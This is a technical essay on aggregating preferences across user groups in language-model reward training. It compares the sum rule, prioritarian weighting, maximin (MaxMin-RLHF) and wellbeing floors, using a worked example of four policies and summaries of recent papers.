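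The same thing can happen to the company. Suppose it gives its worst-off user a weight of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. The average weight is 85.5 in Group 3, 40.5 in Group 1 and 5.5 in Group 2, and R scores highest. Group 2's average weight is less than a seventh of Group 1's, although its members are only one point better off under P, because the weights depend on users' ranks and not on the size of the gaps between them. Now suppose the company gains 200 users at level 12 whom the choice does not affect. Everyone else's weight rises by 200, which makes the groups' weights much closer in proportion, and Q now scores highest. Under the priority rule, the new users would add the same amount to every policy's score, so the ranking of the policies would not change.

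### Choosing the inequality aversion

The company can set γ by asking a question about a small trade. If a change raises somebody at level 3 by 0.01, how large a loss to somebody at level 6 would be acceptable in return? The Atkinson weights are 3^(−γ) and 6^(−γ), so each small unit gained at level 3 justifies a loss of up to

(6/3)^γ = 2^γ units at level 6

Someone who would accept a loss of at most 0.01 is a utilitarian. A maximum of 0.02 corresponds to γ = 1, and a maximum of 0.04 to γ = 2.

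The amounts have to be small because weights change as people's levels change. If the person at level 3 gains a whole point, the acceptable loss is 1.5 points at γ = 1 and 2 points at γ = 2. A loss of 3 points is not acceptable at any value of γ, because the loser would fall to level 3, where the other person started. An answer of "twice as much" therefore implies γ = 1 if the question is about hundredths of a point, but γ = 2 if it is about whole points.

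Asking people about other levels helps the company choose between the two formulas. Suppose people accept a ratio of 2 between levels 3 and 6. The Atkinson form then implies a ratio of 10/7, or about 1.4, between levels 7 and 10. The Kolm–Pollak form implies a ratio of 2, because it depends only on the difference between levels, which is 3 in both cases. If people's answers fit neither pattern, the company may need a different concave function.

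### What the company chooses

The table applies several values of γ to the company. The weights are those at policy P, relative to a member of Group 1.

| γ | Acceptable loss at level 6 per small unit gained at level 3 | Weight in Group 2 | Weight in Group 3 | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Q |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 1.53 | Q |
| 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 2.33 | R |
| 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 5.44 | R |
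| 10 | 1,024 | 0.26 | 4,784 | R |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 26,045 | S |

At γ = 1, the score is the sum of the logarithms of people's levels, so a change in the score depends on the proportion by which each person's level changes. Moving from Q to R raises each member of Group 3 from 3.2 to 4 and lowers each member of Group 2 from 10 to 8. The logarithm rises by 0.223 for each member of Group 3 and falls by the same amount for each member of Group 2, but Group 3 has three times as many members. The changes for Group 3's 30 members add 6.7 to the score, while those for Group 2 subtract 2.2 and those for Group 1 subtract 3.6, so R scores 0.8 higher than Q.

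R ranks highest for every γ between about 0.82 and 10.7. S overtakes it only at extreme values because S gives Group 3 only slightly more than R does. At γ = 10, the rule is close to maximin when it compares people far apart in wellbeing, but the large losses S would impose on 60 people still outweigh the tiny gain for Group 3.

The priority rule's choice also depends on how many people are badly off. If Group 3 had 26 members instead of 30 and nothing else changed, the company would choose Q at γ = 1. At γ = 2, it would choose R as long as Group 3 had at least 13 members. Under the sum rule, Group 3 would need at least 56 members for the company to choose R. A very small group of badly off users can therefore lose out under the priority rule, though it has more influence than under the sum rule.

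Sums of logarithms are hard to explain to anyone outside the company. The equally distributed equivalent is easier to understand. It is the level of wellbeing that would give the same priority score if everyone had it. At γ = 1, the equivalent is 5.64 for Q and 5.68 for R, while the average levels are 6.04 and 5.84. Inequality therefore lowers the equivalent below the average by 0.40 for Q and 0.16 for R. A developer who thinks inequality is bad in itself could defend the same choice as a balance between a high average and low inequality.

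### A training loop

To train for the priority rule, the company can keep the separate reward models it would use for the sum rule, with their scores in a common unit of wellbeing. The change is in how it combines them:

1. Estimate each group's wellbeing level under the current model, from surveys and outside data.
2. Compute each group's welfare weight, which is w^(−γ) in the Atkinson form.
3. Multiply each group's reward by its share of users and its welfare weight, and add up the results.
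4. Train the policy a little way towards answers with a high combined reward.
5. Estimate the levels again, recompute the weights and repeat until the policy stops changing.

At P with γ = 1, the three groups make up 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 of the users and contribute 0.43, 0.06 and 0.50 of the reward. Group 3 contributes half the reward although it has less than a third of the users.

The last step, recomputing the weights, prevents overshooting. Suppose γ = 5 and the company never updates the weights it computed at P. A point for a member of Group 3 always counts 69 times as much as a point for a member of Group 1, and the company ends up at S. If it instead recomputes the weights at R, the ratio falls to about 10, because Group 3 is now at 4 and Group 1 at 6.4. At that ratio, the gain from moving to S is too small to justify the losses, so training stops at R, which is the right answer for γ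 = 5.

A real assistant may affect people's lives much less than the company's assistant does. If training raises a user's wellbeing from 3 to 3.1, the user's weight at γ = 1 falls by about 3 per cent, so a developer could compute the weights once before training. Most of the extra work is then in the first step, measuring how well users' lives are going, because no part of the usual training pipeline does this.

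### Methods that favour the worse served

Existing methods avoid that cost by using the model's own reward scores in place of wellbeing levels. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train one model for several groups while each group keeps its data private. A server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group returns a reward between 0 and 1. The server keeps a running average hᵢ of group i's past rewards, in which the latest round counts for 20 per cent, and computes

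aᵢ = exp((1 − hᵢ)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. For an answer with rewards r₁, …, r_N from the N groups, the combined reward is

log[(exp(a₁r₁) + … + exp(a_N r_N)) / N]

When the groups' rewards are already almost equal, the server uses their plain average instead.

The formula for aᵢ is the Kolm–Pollak weight with α = 10, applied to past rewards, because exp((1 − h)/0.1) is proportional to exp(−10h). The combined reward matches Kolm–Pollak less closely because its exponents are positive. Differentiating it shows that group i's actual weight is proportional to aᵢ exp(aᵢrᵢ), so for a given aᵢ, a group counts for slightly more on answers that already suit it. This hardly matters with many groups, since every aᵢ is small. Srewa and colleagues adapted their formula from one that Park and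 colleagues proposed in 2024. The original uses one fixed exponent for everybody, and when that exponent is negative, it ranks answers exactly as Kolm–Pollak does.

The experiments used opinion surveys. In the main test, the model predicted how people in different countries answered questions from a set of 2,554 on global attitudes. It earned a higher reward when its predicted shares were closer to each country's answers, as estimated by another model. Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with training on the average reward and on the lowest reward. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

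| Model | Average reward | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

The largest improvement over averaging was 28 per cent, on a different task in which the model ranked the answer options. With Gemma, the worst-served group's score on that task rose from 0.359 to 0.461. But on a survey of US demographic groups, the smallest model averaged 0.780 with APPA, lower than the 0.823 it averaged with training on the lowest reward.

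Oddly, APPA beat training on the lowest reward even for the worst-served group. One possible reason is that lowest-reward training uses the reward of the least satisfied group for each answer separately, while the table reports the group with the lowest average over all questions. APPA's running averages are closer to what the table measures. The evidence is limited because the models had at most 3 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions, and the tables give no margins of error.

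For the company, the bigger limitation is that hᵢ measures how well the model matches a group's opinions. The US groups included people with incomes above $100,000, and APPA would give them extra weight if the model predicted their opinions badly, however well their lives were going.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, offer an adjustable exponent, although it does a different job. They combine several reward scores as

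(c₁r₁^p + … + c_m r_m^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

where the c's are fixed weights. For positive scores, this produces the same ranking as a weighted Atkinson form with γ = 1 − p. But the scores are for objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so a low p helps whichever objective an answer serves worst and does nothing for badly off people.

A separate exponent, q ≥ 1, controls the weighting across groups. Each group has a target for its rewards, and a group at distance d from its target gets a weight proportional to d^(2q−1). If one group is twice as far from its target as another, it gets twice the weight at q = 1 and eight times the weight at q = 2. A group that has reached its target gets no weight, whereas the priority rule always gives everyone some weight.

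Their algorithm resembles the company's loop. It fixes the weights, finds the best policy for that weighted sum, measures the results and updates the weights. The practical version saves training time by combining models already trained for each objective. In tests with two groups, it came closer to the targets than a variant of maximin training in 7 of 10 settings, but the goal in those tests was to meet both groups' targets at once, and they did not use q. Xiong and Singh also found that applying the power formula directly to reward scores worked poorly, possibly because they had to replace negative scores with zero, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Any developer who puts reward scores into the Atkinson form will face this problem, because reward scores have no natural zero.

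The choice of formula may matter little if some answers suit nearly everyone. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that predicted how much each participant would agree with several candidate statements, then used a welfare function to pick one. The researchers compared a utilitarian function, an egalitarian one and the Bernoulli–Nash function (γ = 1). They found no clear effect, perhaps because even the utilitarian function raised agreement among the least satisfied participants. The company's four policies conflict more sharply, and γ does change the result there.

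There appears to be no published method that weights users' feedback by their lifetime wellbeing, though one could easily exist in so large a literature. Ding and colleagues' method for allocating human labels could include such weights. It favours users whose preferences the training data represent badly, and it also lets the developer assign a fixed extra weight to any chosen group. In the experiments, the researchers chose a random tenth of the simulated users and doubled their weight in one setting. With that setting and human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, training closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predictive accuracy between using only AI-generated labels and using only true ones. A developer with survey data could instead set the fixed weight to w^(−γ), and the method would then collect more accurate labels from worse-off users. The reward itself would still need welfare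 weights, because better data about Group 3's preferences do not make those preferences count for more.

### Is the value of γ arbitrary?

Apart from objections about risk, the most common complaint about the priority rule is that nothing determines γ. Its defenders largely leave the number open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* lists the choice of function among the topics it has no space to cover. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim present it as an advantage that the person applying the rule can choose the degree of priority they judge reasonable. A critic will answer that a rule that can support Q, R or S gives the company little guidance.

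One reply is that the sum rule and maximin also fix a degree of priority, at zero and at the maximum. Adler and Treich note more generally that anyone who recommends a policy makes a moral commitment, whether or not they state it. But a utilitarian can say that a simple principle supports zero: if two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the option with the larger gain is better. Any ranking that follows this principle and meets the basic conditions that the priority rule also meets must be the sum rule, whereas no equally simple moral principle picks out γ = 2.

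Setting γ = 1 prevents one kind of measurement error from affecting the choice of policy. If the company records Group 1's levels in the wrong unit, so that all of them are ten times too high, every policy's score rises by the same amount, 60 × log 10, and R still wins. With any other value of γ, such an error can change the choice. A developer who has a reliable zero but doubts that the units match across groups therefore has a practical, but not a moral, reason to use γ = 1.

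A single number for inequality aversion may also be too simple. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage and similar decisions, develops social welfare functions in which inequality aversion can vary with circumstances. That might fit people's judgments better, but a developer would have more to specify.

How serious the objection is depends on the options. The company chooses R at any γ between 0.82 and 10.7, whether it would accept a loss of 2 or of 1,000 small units at level 6 for each unit gained at level 3. People who disagree about γ would therefore have to settle their disagreement only if some of them favoured a value outside that range. Arbitrariness is more worrying when the company already favours a policy, because it can then look for a γ that supports it. It can guard against this by settling γ before anyone calculates which policy wins.

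### Counting diminishing returns twice

Utilitarians also suspect that the priority rule counts the same thing twice. Suppose a person's wellbeing level is the square root of their yearly income in thousands of dollars, so someone with $9,000 is at level 3 and someone with $36,000 is at level 6. An extra dollar adds twice as much wellbeing for the poorer person, which the sum rule already takes into account. With γ = 1, the priority rule doubles the poorer person's weight again, so the dollar counts four times as much. If the reason for helping the poor is that money does more for them, the second doubling looks like a mistake.

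Prioritarians answer that the two doublings represent different things. The square root describes how money turns into wellbeing, and γ describes how much a gain in wellbeing matters. Adler and Treich separate these in their work on climate policy, where a utilitarian can accept that extra consumption adds less to the wellbeing of the rich, and a prioritarian also gives extra weight to people at low levels of wellbeing. In Parfit's case, the figures for the two children are already levels of wellbeing, so a parent who chooses the city for the ill child's sake cannot be relying on the diminishing value of money.

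A more technical version of the charge is that the priority rule is just the sum rule with wellbeing measured differently. If we define a new measure of wellbeing as g(w), adding it up gives the priority rule's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking it will support. Under the logarithmic measure, a rise from 1 to 2 would be as large a benefit as a rise from 5 to 10. Someone who believes this about people's lives can be a utilitarian and choose R, but someone who thinks the rise from 5 to 10 is a larger but less urgent benefit needs the priority rule to express that view.

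This defence works only if the company's numbers measure wellbeing alone. If the company asks raters how important it is to help each user and treats their ratings as gains in wellbeing, the raters may already have favoured the worse off. If they doubled Group 3's gains for that reason, the group's effective weight would rise from 2.33 to 4.67 without anyone having chosen it. The company should instead ask how much an answer would improve the user's life, and use only γ to set the extra weight for the worse off.

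The question that sets γ needs the same care. People who hear "level 3" and "level 6" may think of a poor person and a rich one and imagine giving them money. A better question describes a benefit whose size depends less on what people already have, such as an hour's relief from the same pain, for someone whose life has gone badly and for someone whose life has gone well. A person who thinks the relief is worth as much to both but still favours the one whose life has gone badly gives priority to the worse off for its own sake, while a person who is indifferent has no reason to set γ above zero.

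## Protecting the worst off: maximin and wellbeing floors

The maximin rule doesn't need a value for γ. The company chooses S because Group 3 fares best under S, even though moving from R to S raises that group's total wellbeing by only 3 points and lowers the other users' total by 104. The choice would be the same if S gave Group 3 only a thousandth of a point more than R, or if Group 1 had 60 million members instead of 60.

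Rawls's own principle is much narrower than the maximin rule that machine-learning papers often call Rawlsian. Because of that label, developers who want to defend choosing maximin may cite him.

### What the difference principle covers

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. He called this the difference principle. It applies to the distribution of "primary goods", which are things people want whatever else they want: rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls chose these goods partly to avoid measuring how satisfied people are with their lives.

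The principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic organisation, because these shape people's prospects from birth. In a 1974 article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls said he did not mean the principle for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. The least advantaged are a group rather than the single unluckiest person, and Rawls suggested defining that group as unskilled workers or as everyone with less than half the median income.

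| | Difference principle | Maximin in reward training |
|---|---|---|
| What it distributes | Primary goods, chiefly income and wealth | Scores from each group's reward model |
| What it governs | The basic institutions of a society | The answers of one model |
| Who is worst off | The social group with the poorest lifetime prospects | The group of labellers with the lowest current score |
| What comes first | Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity | Nothing |

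The last row matters because Rawls never used the difference principle on its own. In his theory, a gain for the poorest cannot justify taking away anyone's vote, but a training objective that contains only a minimum has no such limit.

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in Sen's work on social choice rather than from Rawls. The rule is to maximise the minimum utility of all individuals in a society. One could argue that a very widely used assistant belongs among a society's basic institutions, as its schools do. That would support applying Rawls's principle to who can get access to the assistant and on what terms, but not obviously to the length or tone of a reply.

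### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would concentrate on the worst position they might occupy. Harsanyi (1975) attacked this reasoning in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Suppose you have a dull, badly paid job in New York and someone offers you an excellent one in Chicago, but you must fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is dying in a plane crash, so a person who follows maximin would stay in New York however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

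Harsanyi also considered a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The second also has terminal cancer, and treatment would extend his life by a few months. The second patient is worse off, so maximin gives him the drug. Harsanyi objected that the rule gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, regardless of how much is at stake for others or how many of them there are.

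Rawls replied that maximin was not meant for small-scale cases, such as a doctor with two patients. Harsanyi answered that basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved. Rawls also argued that the extreme cases would not arise in practice. He admitted it would seem extraordinary if the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars depended on whether the poorest gained or lost a penny. But he thought that in a competitive economy with open social classes, institutions that produced such choices would not be among the realistic options.

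I think neither reply is much use to a developer, who is closer to the doctor than to the founders of a state. Training also makes extreme trade-offs more likely. There are only so many workable forms of institution, but a developer can adjust a model almost continuously, and a process that maximises only the lowest score will make any trade that raises it. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far this can go, but it doesn't depend on how much other users lose for each point gained. In the move from R to S, the other users lose 34.7 points for every point that Group 3 gains.

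### The slightly worse headache

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case against leximin. Darsh and a group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, but Darsh also gets tension headaches, so he is slightly worse off than the rest. One pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly more severe or cure everyone else. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, even if thousands of others stay ill. Maximin requires the same, since Darsh is the worst off whoever gets the pill.

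Very strong priority for the worse off doesn't require this. Suppose Darsh is at level 3 and would fall to 2.9 without the pill, while the only other patient is at 3.1 and would rise to 5 with it. Under the priority rule, the other patient gets the pill even at γ = 10.

Each of the other patients would gain far more than Darsh would lose, so someone who compared people's claims one at a time, without adding them up, would also cure the group. It therefore doesn't help defenders of maximin here that the rule stops many small benefits from outweighing a serious loss to one person, as in Scanlon's example of Jones and the football broadcast.

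The encyclopedia's entry partly answers this. A ranking can violate continuity, as leximin does, without giving anyone absolute priority over a large enough group. One example applies the priority rule first and breaks exact ties with a second priority rule that uses a different concave function. Violating continuity therefore doesn't by itself make a ranking extreme, but leximin and maximin still give the worst off absolute priority over any number of better-off people.

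The remaining arguments for maximin are mostly practical. The company can apply it without measuring the size of any gain, and no majority, however large, can outweigh Group 3. These are real advantages if the alternative policies make the other users only slightly worse off, but they are weaker reasons for S.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF starts from comparisons that record which user made each choice, but not which group the user belongs to. It has to find the groups first:

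1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments settle.

This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into groups. Suppose a user has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.50, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.12. The algorithm assigns the user to the first model's group because its product is higher.

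The second stage trains the policy. At each step, the developer scores the current policy's answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy slightly in that group's favour. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model applies. Each update gives all the weight to one group. If two groups have nearly equal averages, the updates alternate between them, and each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. If the company ran the procedure on true wellbeing levels, Group 3 would be the lowest at every step and receive every update until the policy reached S.

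In the main experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated users from two groups of 30, and the clustering procedure had sorted them all correctly after four rounds. But it groups people by the answers they prefer, and people who prefer similar answers may live in different circumstances. If rich and poor users both like short replies, it will put them in the same group, and prioritizing the lowest-scoring group won't single out the poor ones. A company that already knows who is in Group 3 should use its own records instead of clustering.

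The groups' scores are also hard to compare, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same features of the prompt and answer. This makes the comparison well defined, but the zero point then depends on which features a neural network computes and is unrelated to how well anyone is living.

### The win rates

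A small first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and the other fifth wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 2023 model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on 50 prompts. The table averages the results over the three pairs. In the rows for pooled training, the ratio is of users in the first group to users in the second.

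| Training | Wins for first group (%) | Wins for second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Pooled, 1 : 1 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Pooled, 2 : 1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Pooled, 6 : 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Pooled, 10 : 1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

The second group does nearly 12 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under pooled training at 10:1. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had an even mix of users in its training data, so it is fairer to compare it with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, the second group gains 4.3 points and the first gains 1.4. With 50 prompts for each pair, an average of this kind has a standard error of about 4 points, so these gains could easily be chance. The rest of the second group's gain over 10:1 training may come from the balance of the data, which a developer can correct without maximin.

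The first group lost nothing from the rule either, which suggests that some answers suited both groups, as short positive reviews did in the GPT-2 test. Harsanyi's objections and the headache case concern choices where the worst off can gain only if others lose a great deal. These experiments contain no such choice, so we can infer little from them about what happens between R and S.

### The group with the largest loss

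Another method looks for the worst group in a different place. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-Free RLHF*. As Brodkey and colleagues describe it, the method tells the policy which group a user belongs to and trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It minimises the largest training loss of any group:

minimise over π: max(L₁(π), …, L_K(π))

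Here Lₖ(π) is the average loss on group k's comparisons. During training, the method keeps increasing the weight on groups whose losses are larger.

A group's loss measures how badly the policy predicts its choices, but some choices are hard for any policy to predict. Suppose one group splits 60–40 on every comparison. Even a policy that gets these proportions exactly right has a loss of 0.67 per comparison. Another group splits 95–5, so its loss could be as low as 0.20. If the policy gives the second group's favourite only a 52 per cent chance of winning, that group's loss is 0.66. The method would still prioritise the first group, even though only the second group's loss can be reduced.

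Brodkey and colleagues point out more generally that a bound on the largest loss doesn't limit how far each group is from its own best achievable result. A developer could correct the example above by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing the losses. The adjusted losses still wouldn't measure wellbeing levels, which don't affect people's choices between answers. A group may be hard to predict because its members disagree, hardly care which answer they get, or label carelessly.

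### When the worst-served group has few labels

Maximin depends heavily on one group's reward model, which may be the least reliable one. A pooled model learns from everybody's comparisons, while MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate model to each group and then trains mainly on the reward from the lowest-scoring group's model. If that group supplied few labels, training optimizes for the errors in its reward model as well as its real preferences. The developer may also misjudge which group scores lowest.

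Mukherjee and colleagues trace the first problem to the number of labels from each group. The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of that number, so a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons has a bound about ten times as wide as one based on the whole dataset. When the researchers reran the film-review experiment with different mixes of users, MaxMin-RLHF's results for the minority got worse as the minority's share fell. The minority needed about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

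Identifying the worst-served group also takes extra data. In one analysis, the amount grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the worst-served group and the next in how evenly their preferences spread probability over the possible answers. If the gap halves, the developer needs about 16 times as much extra data. A small gap matters less in some cases, because mixing up two groups with almost equal scores often does little harm to the minimum, though it can still change which policy is chosen.

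Their repair, SharedRep-RLHF, starts from the idea that groups who disagree overall may still care about many of the same things. It gives group u the reward

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · (B w_u)

The list φ(x, y) contains the features that a language model computes from the prompt and answer. B is a table whose columns represent a few shared traits, and w_u is the group's own mix of those traits, given as non-negative weights that add up to 1. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B. The film-review test used two traits, so the minority's labels then had to determine only one free number instead of several hundred. The policy stage still uses maximin.

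The error bound now shrinks as the whole dataset grows. It must be incomplete, because it has no term for the group's own share of the data, and the developer couldn't estimate the mix of a group with no labels.

In the first of two main tests, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mostly positive and partly short. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted brevity, while the minority mostly wanted a Socratic style based on asking questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

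| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Maximin with the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing helps when the minority is very small. Its largest advantage is in mathematics with a minority of 5 per cent. By the minority's standards, answers from SharedRep-RLHF beat those of the model trained on true rewards 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for MaxMin-RLHF. With minorities of 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF does better, winning 31 and 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 23 per cent for SharedRep-RLHF. A plausible reason is that a group with enough labels of its own does better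 with a model that doesn't force its preferences into shared traits.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact crossing point. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower in mathematics with 5 per cent minority data than with 1 per cent, which makes no sense as a trend and suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The film-review test also suited the repair, because the minority's preferences were a mixture of two simple traits and the majority cared about one of them. The repair would help less for a group that wants something nobody else has an opinion about.

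The alternative is to collect more labels from the small group, which can be expensive. At η = 1, a member of Group 3 picks S over R only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the company would need about 1,600 comparisons of R with S from that group before S's lead was twice its standard error. The two policies differ by only 0.1 points for members of Group 3, but by 104 points for everyone else. Maximin therefore bases the decision on the preferences of the people with the least at stake, and those preferences must be measured very precisely.

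### Wellbeing floors

A milder form of protection sets a wellbeing floor for the worst-off group and chooses the policy with the highest total wellbeing among those that meet it. Above the floor, Group 3's gains count the same as anyone else's, so the company doesn't have to raise Group 3 by another tenth of a point no matter how much other groups lose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a floor amounts to a set of welfare weights. Take one protected person i with a floor of b. To enforce the floor, add a term to the total:

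w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + μ(wᵢ − b)

If the policy with the highest total already meets the floor, μ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, μ takes a positive value at which the best policy just reaches the floor, and that policy maximises a total in which person i has a weight of 1 + μ and everyone else has a weight of 1. With several floors, each protected person has a separate μ, which can be positive only if their floor binds, meaning that they end up exactly at it.

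The number μ is also the rate at which the highest achievable total falls as the company raises the floor. This rate never decreases as the floor rises, so each further increase of the same size lowers the total by at least as much as the one before. The proof assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the model can mix its choices, which makes any outcome between two achievable ones achievable too.

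The researchers suggest several places to put a floor. It could guarantee that nobody does worse than they would with a model that answers at random, or in the lottery over labellers. It could cap each person's loss at some fraction of the most they could have gained. At its highest, the floor equals the largest minimum that any policy can achieve, which gives a maximin policy. If several policies tie, the rule selects the one with the largest total. A developer who raises the floor step by step moves from the sum rule to maximin.

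The researchers tested floors on the same 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Some of these annotators had done worse than they would have with random answers, both under pooled training and under the policy with the highest total welfare. With floors, no annotator fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor approached the level of random answers. The researchers don't quantify the loss.

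Most of the welfare loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. The result was similar when each person's floor let them lose at most 5 per cent of their own best possible outcome. A floor for someone whose tastes are opposed to nearly everyone else's can therefore greatly reduce other people's welfare, whether or not that person's life is going badly. These calculations measure welfare as the benefit from the model's choices relative to random ones, so the floors protect people the model serves less well, who may not be the people with the lowest wellbeing. To protect the worse off, the company has to define its floor in terms of wellbeing levels.

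### A floor for Group 3

Suppose the company requires an expected wellbeing level of at least 3.5 for Group 3. The sum rule's choice, Q, gives the group only 3.2. R gives it 4, which is more than the floor demands. If the company can train a model that behaves like R part of the time and like Q otherwise, and if expected wellbeing is the corresponding average, the share p of R must satisfy

3.2 + 0.8p = 3.5

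This gives p = 0.375, so the best policy is 62.5 per cent Q and 37.5 per cent R. Group 1 is then at 6.65, Group 2 at 9.25 and Group 3 at 3.5, for a total of 596.5. The floor lowers the total by 7.5 points compared with Q.

Moving completely from Q to R lowers the total by 20 and raises Group 3's combined wellbeing by 24. Each point Group 3 gains therefore lowers the total by 20/24, or 0.83, which implies a weight of 1.83 for each member of that group. With this weight, Q and R both score 684, while P scores 665 and S scores 585.5.

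| Floor for Group 3 | Best policy | Total | Weight per member of Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 or lower | Q | 604 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 62.5% Q, 37.5% R | 596.5 | 1.83 |
| 3.9 | 12.5% Q, 87.5% R | 586.5 | 1.83 |
| 4.05 | 50% R, 50% S | 533.5 | 34.7 |
| 4.1 | S | 483 | 34.7 or more |
| Above 4.1 | None | – | – |

The company can't simply train with the weight fixed at 1.83, because Q and R tie at that weight. The weighted total therefore doesn't determine how much of each to use, and training might end at either. A safer procedure is to start with a weight of 1, estimate Group 3's wellbeing at regular intervals, and raise the weight when the group is below the floor and lower it when the group is above. The average of the policies produced during training can then settle near the right mixture. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) addresses a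 related problem. According to Brodkey and colleagues, its method maximises the welfare of a target population subject to minimum welfare levels for protected groups, using comparisons the developer has already collected from each.

A floor on expected wellbeing also leaves a risk that a group ends up below it. If the company draws one of the two policies at random and releases it to everybody, Group 3 has a 62.5 per cent chance of ending up at 3.2. To guarantee at least 3.5, the company has to release R, which gives up another 12.5 points. Mixing the policies within a single model, so that each user gets some answers of each kind, comes closer to delivering the average.

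### Small groups and the height of the floor

Floors treat small groups very differently from the sum and priority rules. If Group 3 had n members and nothing else changed, moving from Q to R would still cost the other users 44 points and would give Group 3 a total of 0.8n. The weight that enforces a floor of 3.5 would be

44 / (0.8n) = 55/n

This is 1.83 with 30 members, as above, and 18.3 with three. The mixture of Q and R stays the same, because the floor doesn't depend on how many people it protects. Under the priority rule with γ = 1, by contrast, a Group 3 of 26 people was already too small to stop the company from choosing Q.

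This makes floors attractive for a minority that is also badly off, but floors share part of maximin's difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the headache objection against views that give absolute priority to people below a threshold, such as the level at which someone's basic needs are met. If Darsh is just below the threshold and thousands of people are just above it, a trivial loss to him outweighs large gains to all of them. A strict floor has the same effect whenever he would otherwise fall below it.

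One response is to make the floor give way when enough is at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a "public spirit" constraint, which compares every policy with a reference policy and allows a person to lose from the change only if

(1 − s) × personal loss ≤ s × gain in average welfare

The number s runs from 0, where nobody may lose anything, to 1, where only the average matters. If R is the reference, moving to Q lowers the wellbeing of each member of Group 3 by 0.8 points and raises the average by 0.2, so the company may make the move only if s is at least 0.8. But the constraint protects everyone against losses relative to the reference policy, even people who are already very well off. If P were the reference, for example, it would protect Group 1 against both Q and R.

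Rawls doubted that a sum rule with a guaranteed minimum was a real alternative to his own view, because he thought people deciding how high to set the minimum might rely on the difference principle without saying so. The company also has to choose a minimum, and it cannot derive one from the mathematics. It could use an outside standard, such as the level at which people can meet their basic needs. Group 3's level under the current model is another option, but if that model is P, the floor is 3 and makes no difference, because Q already gives the group 3.2.

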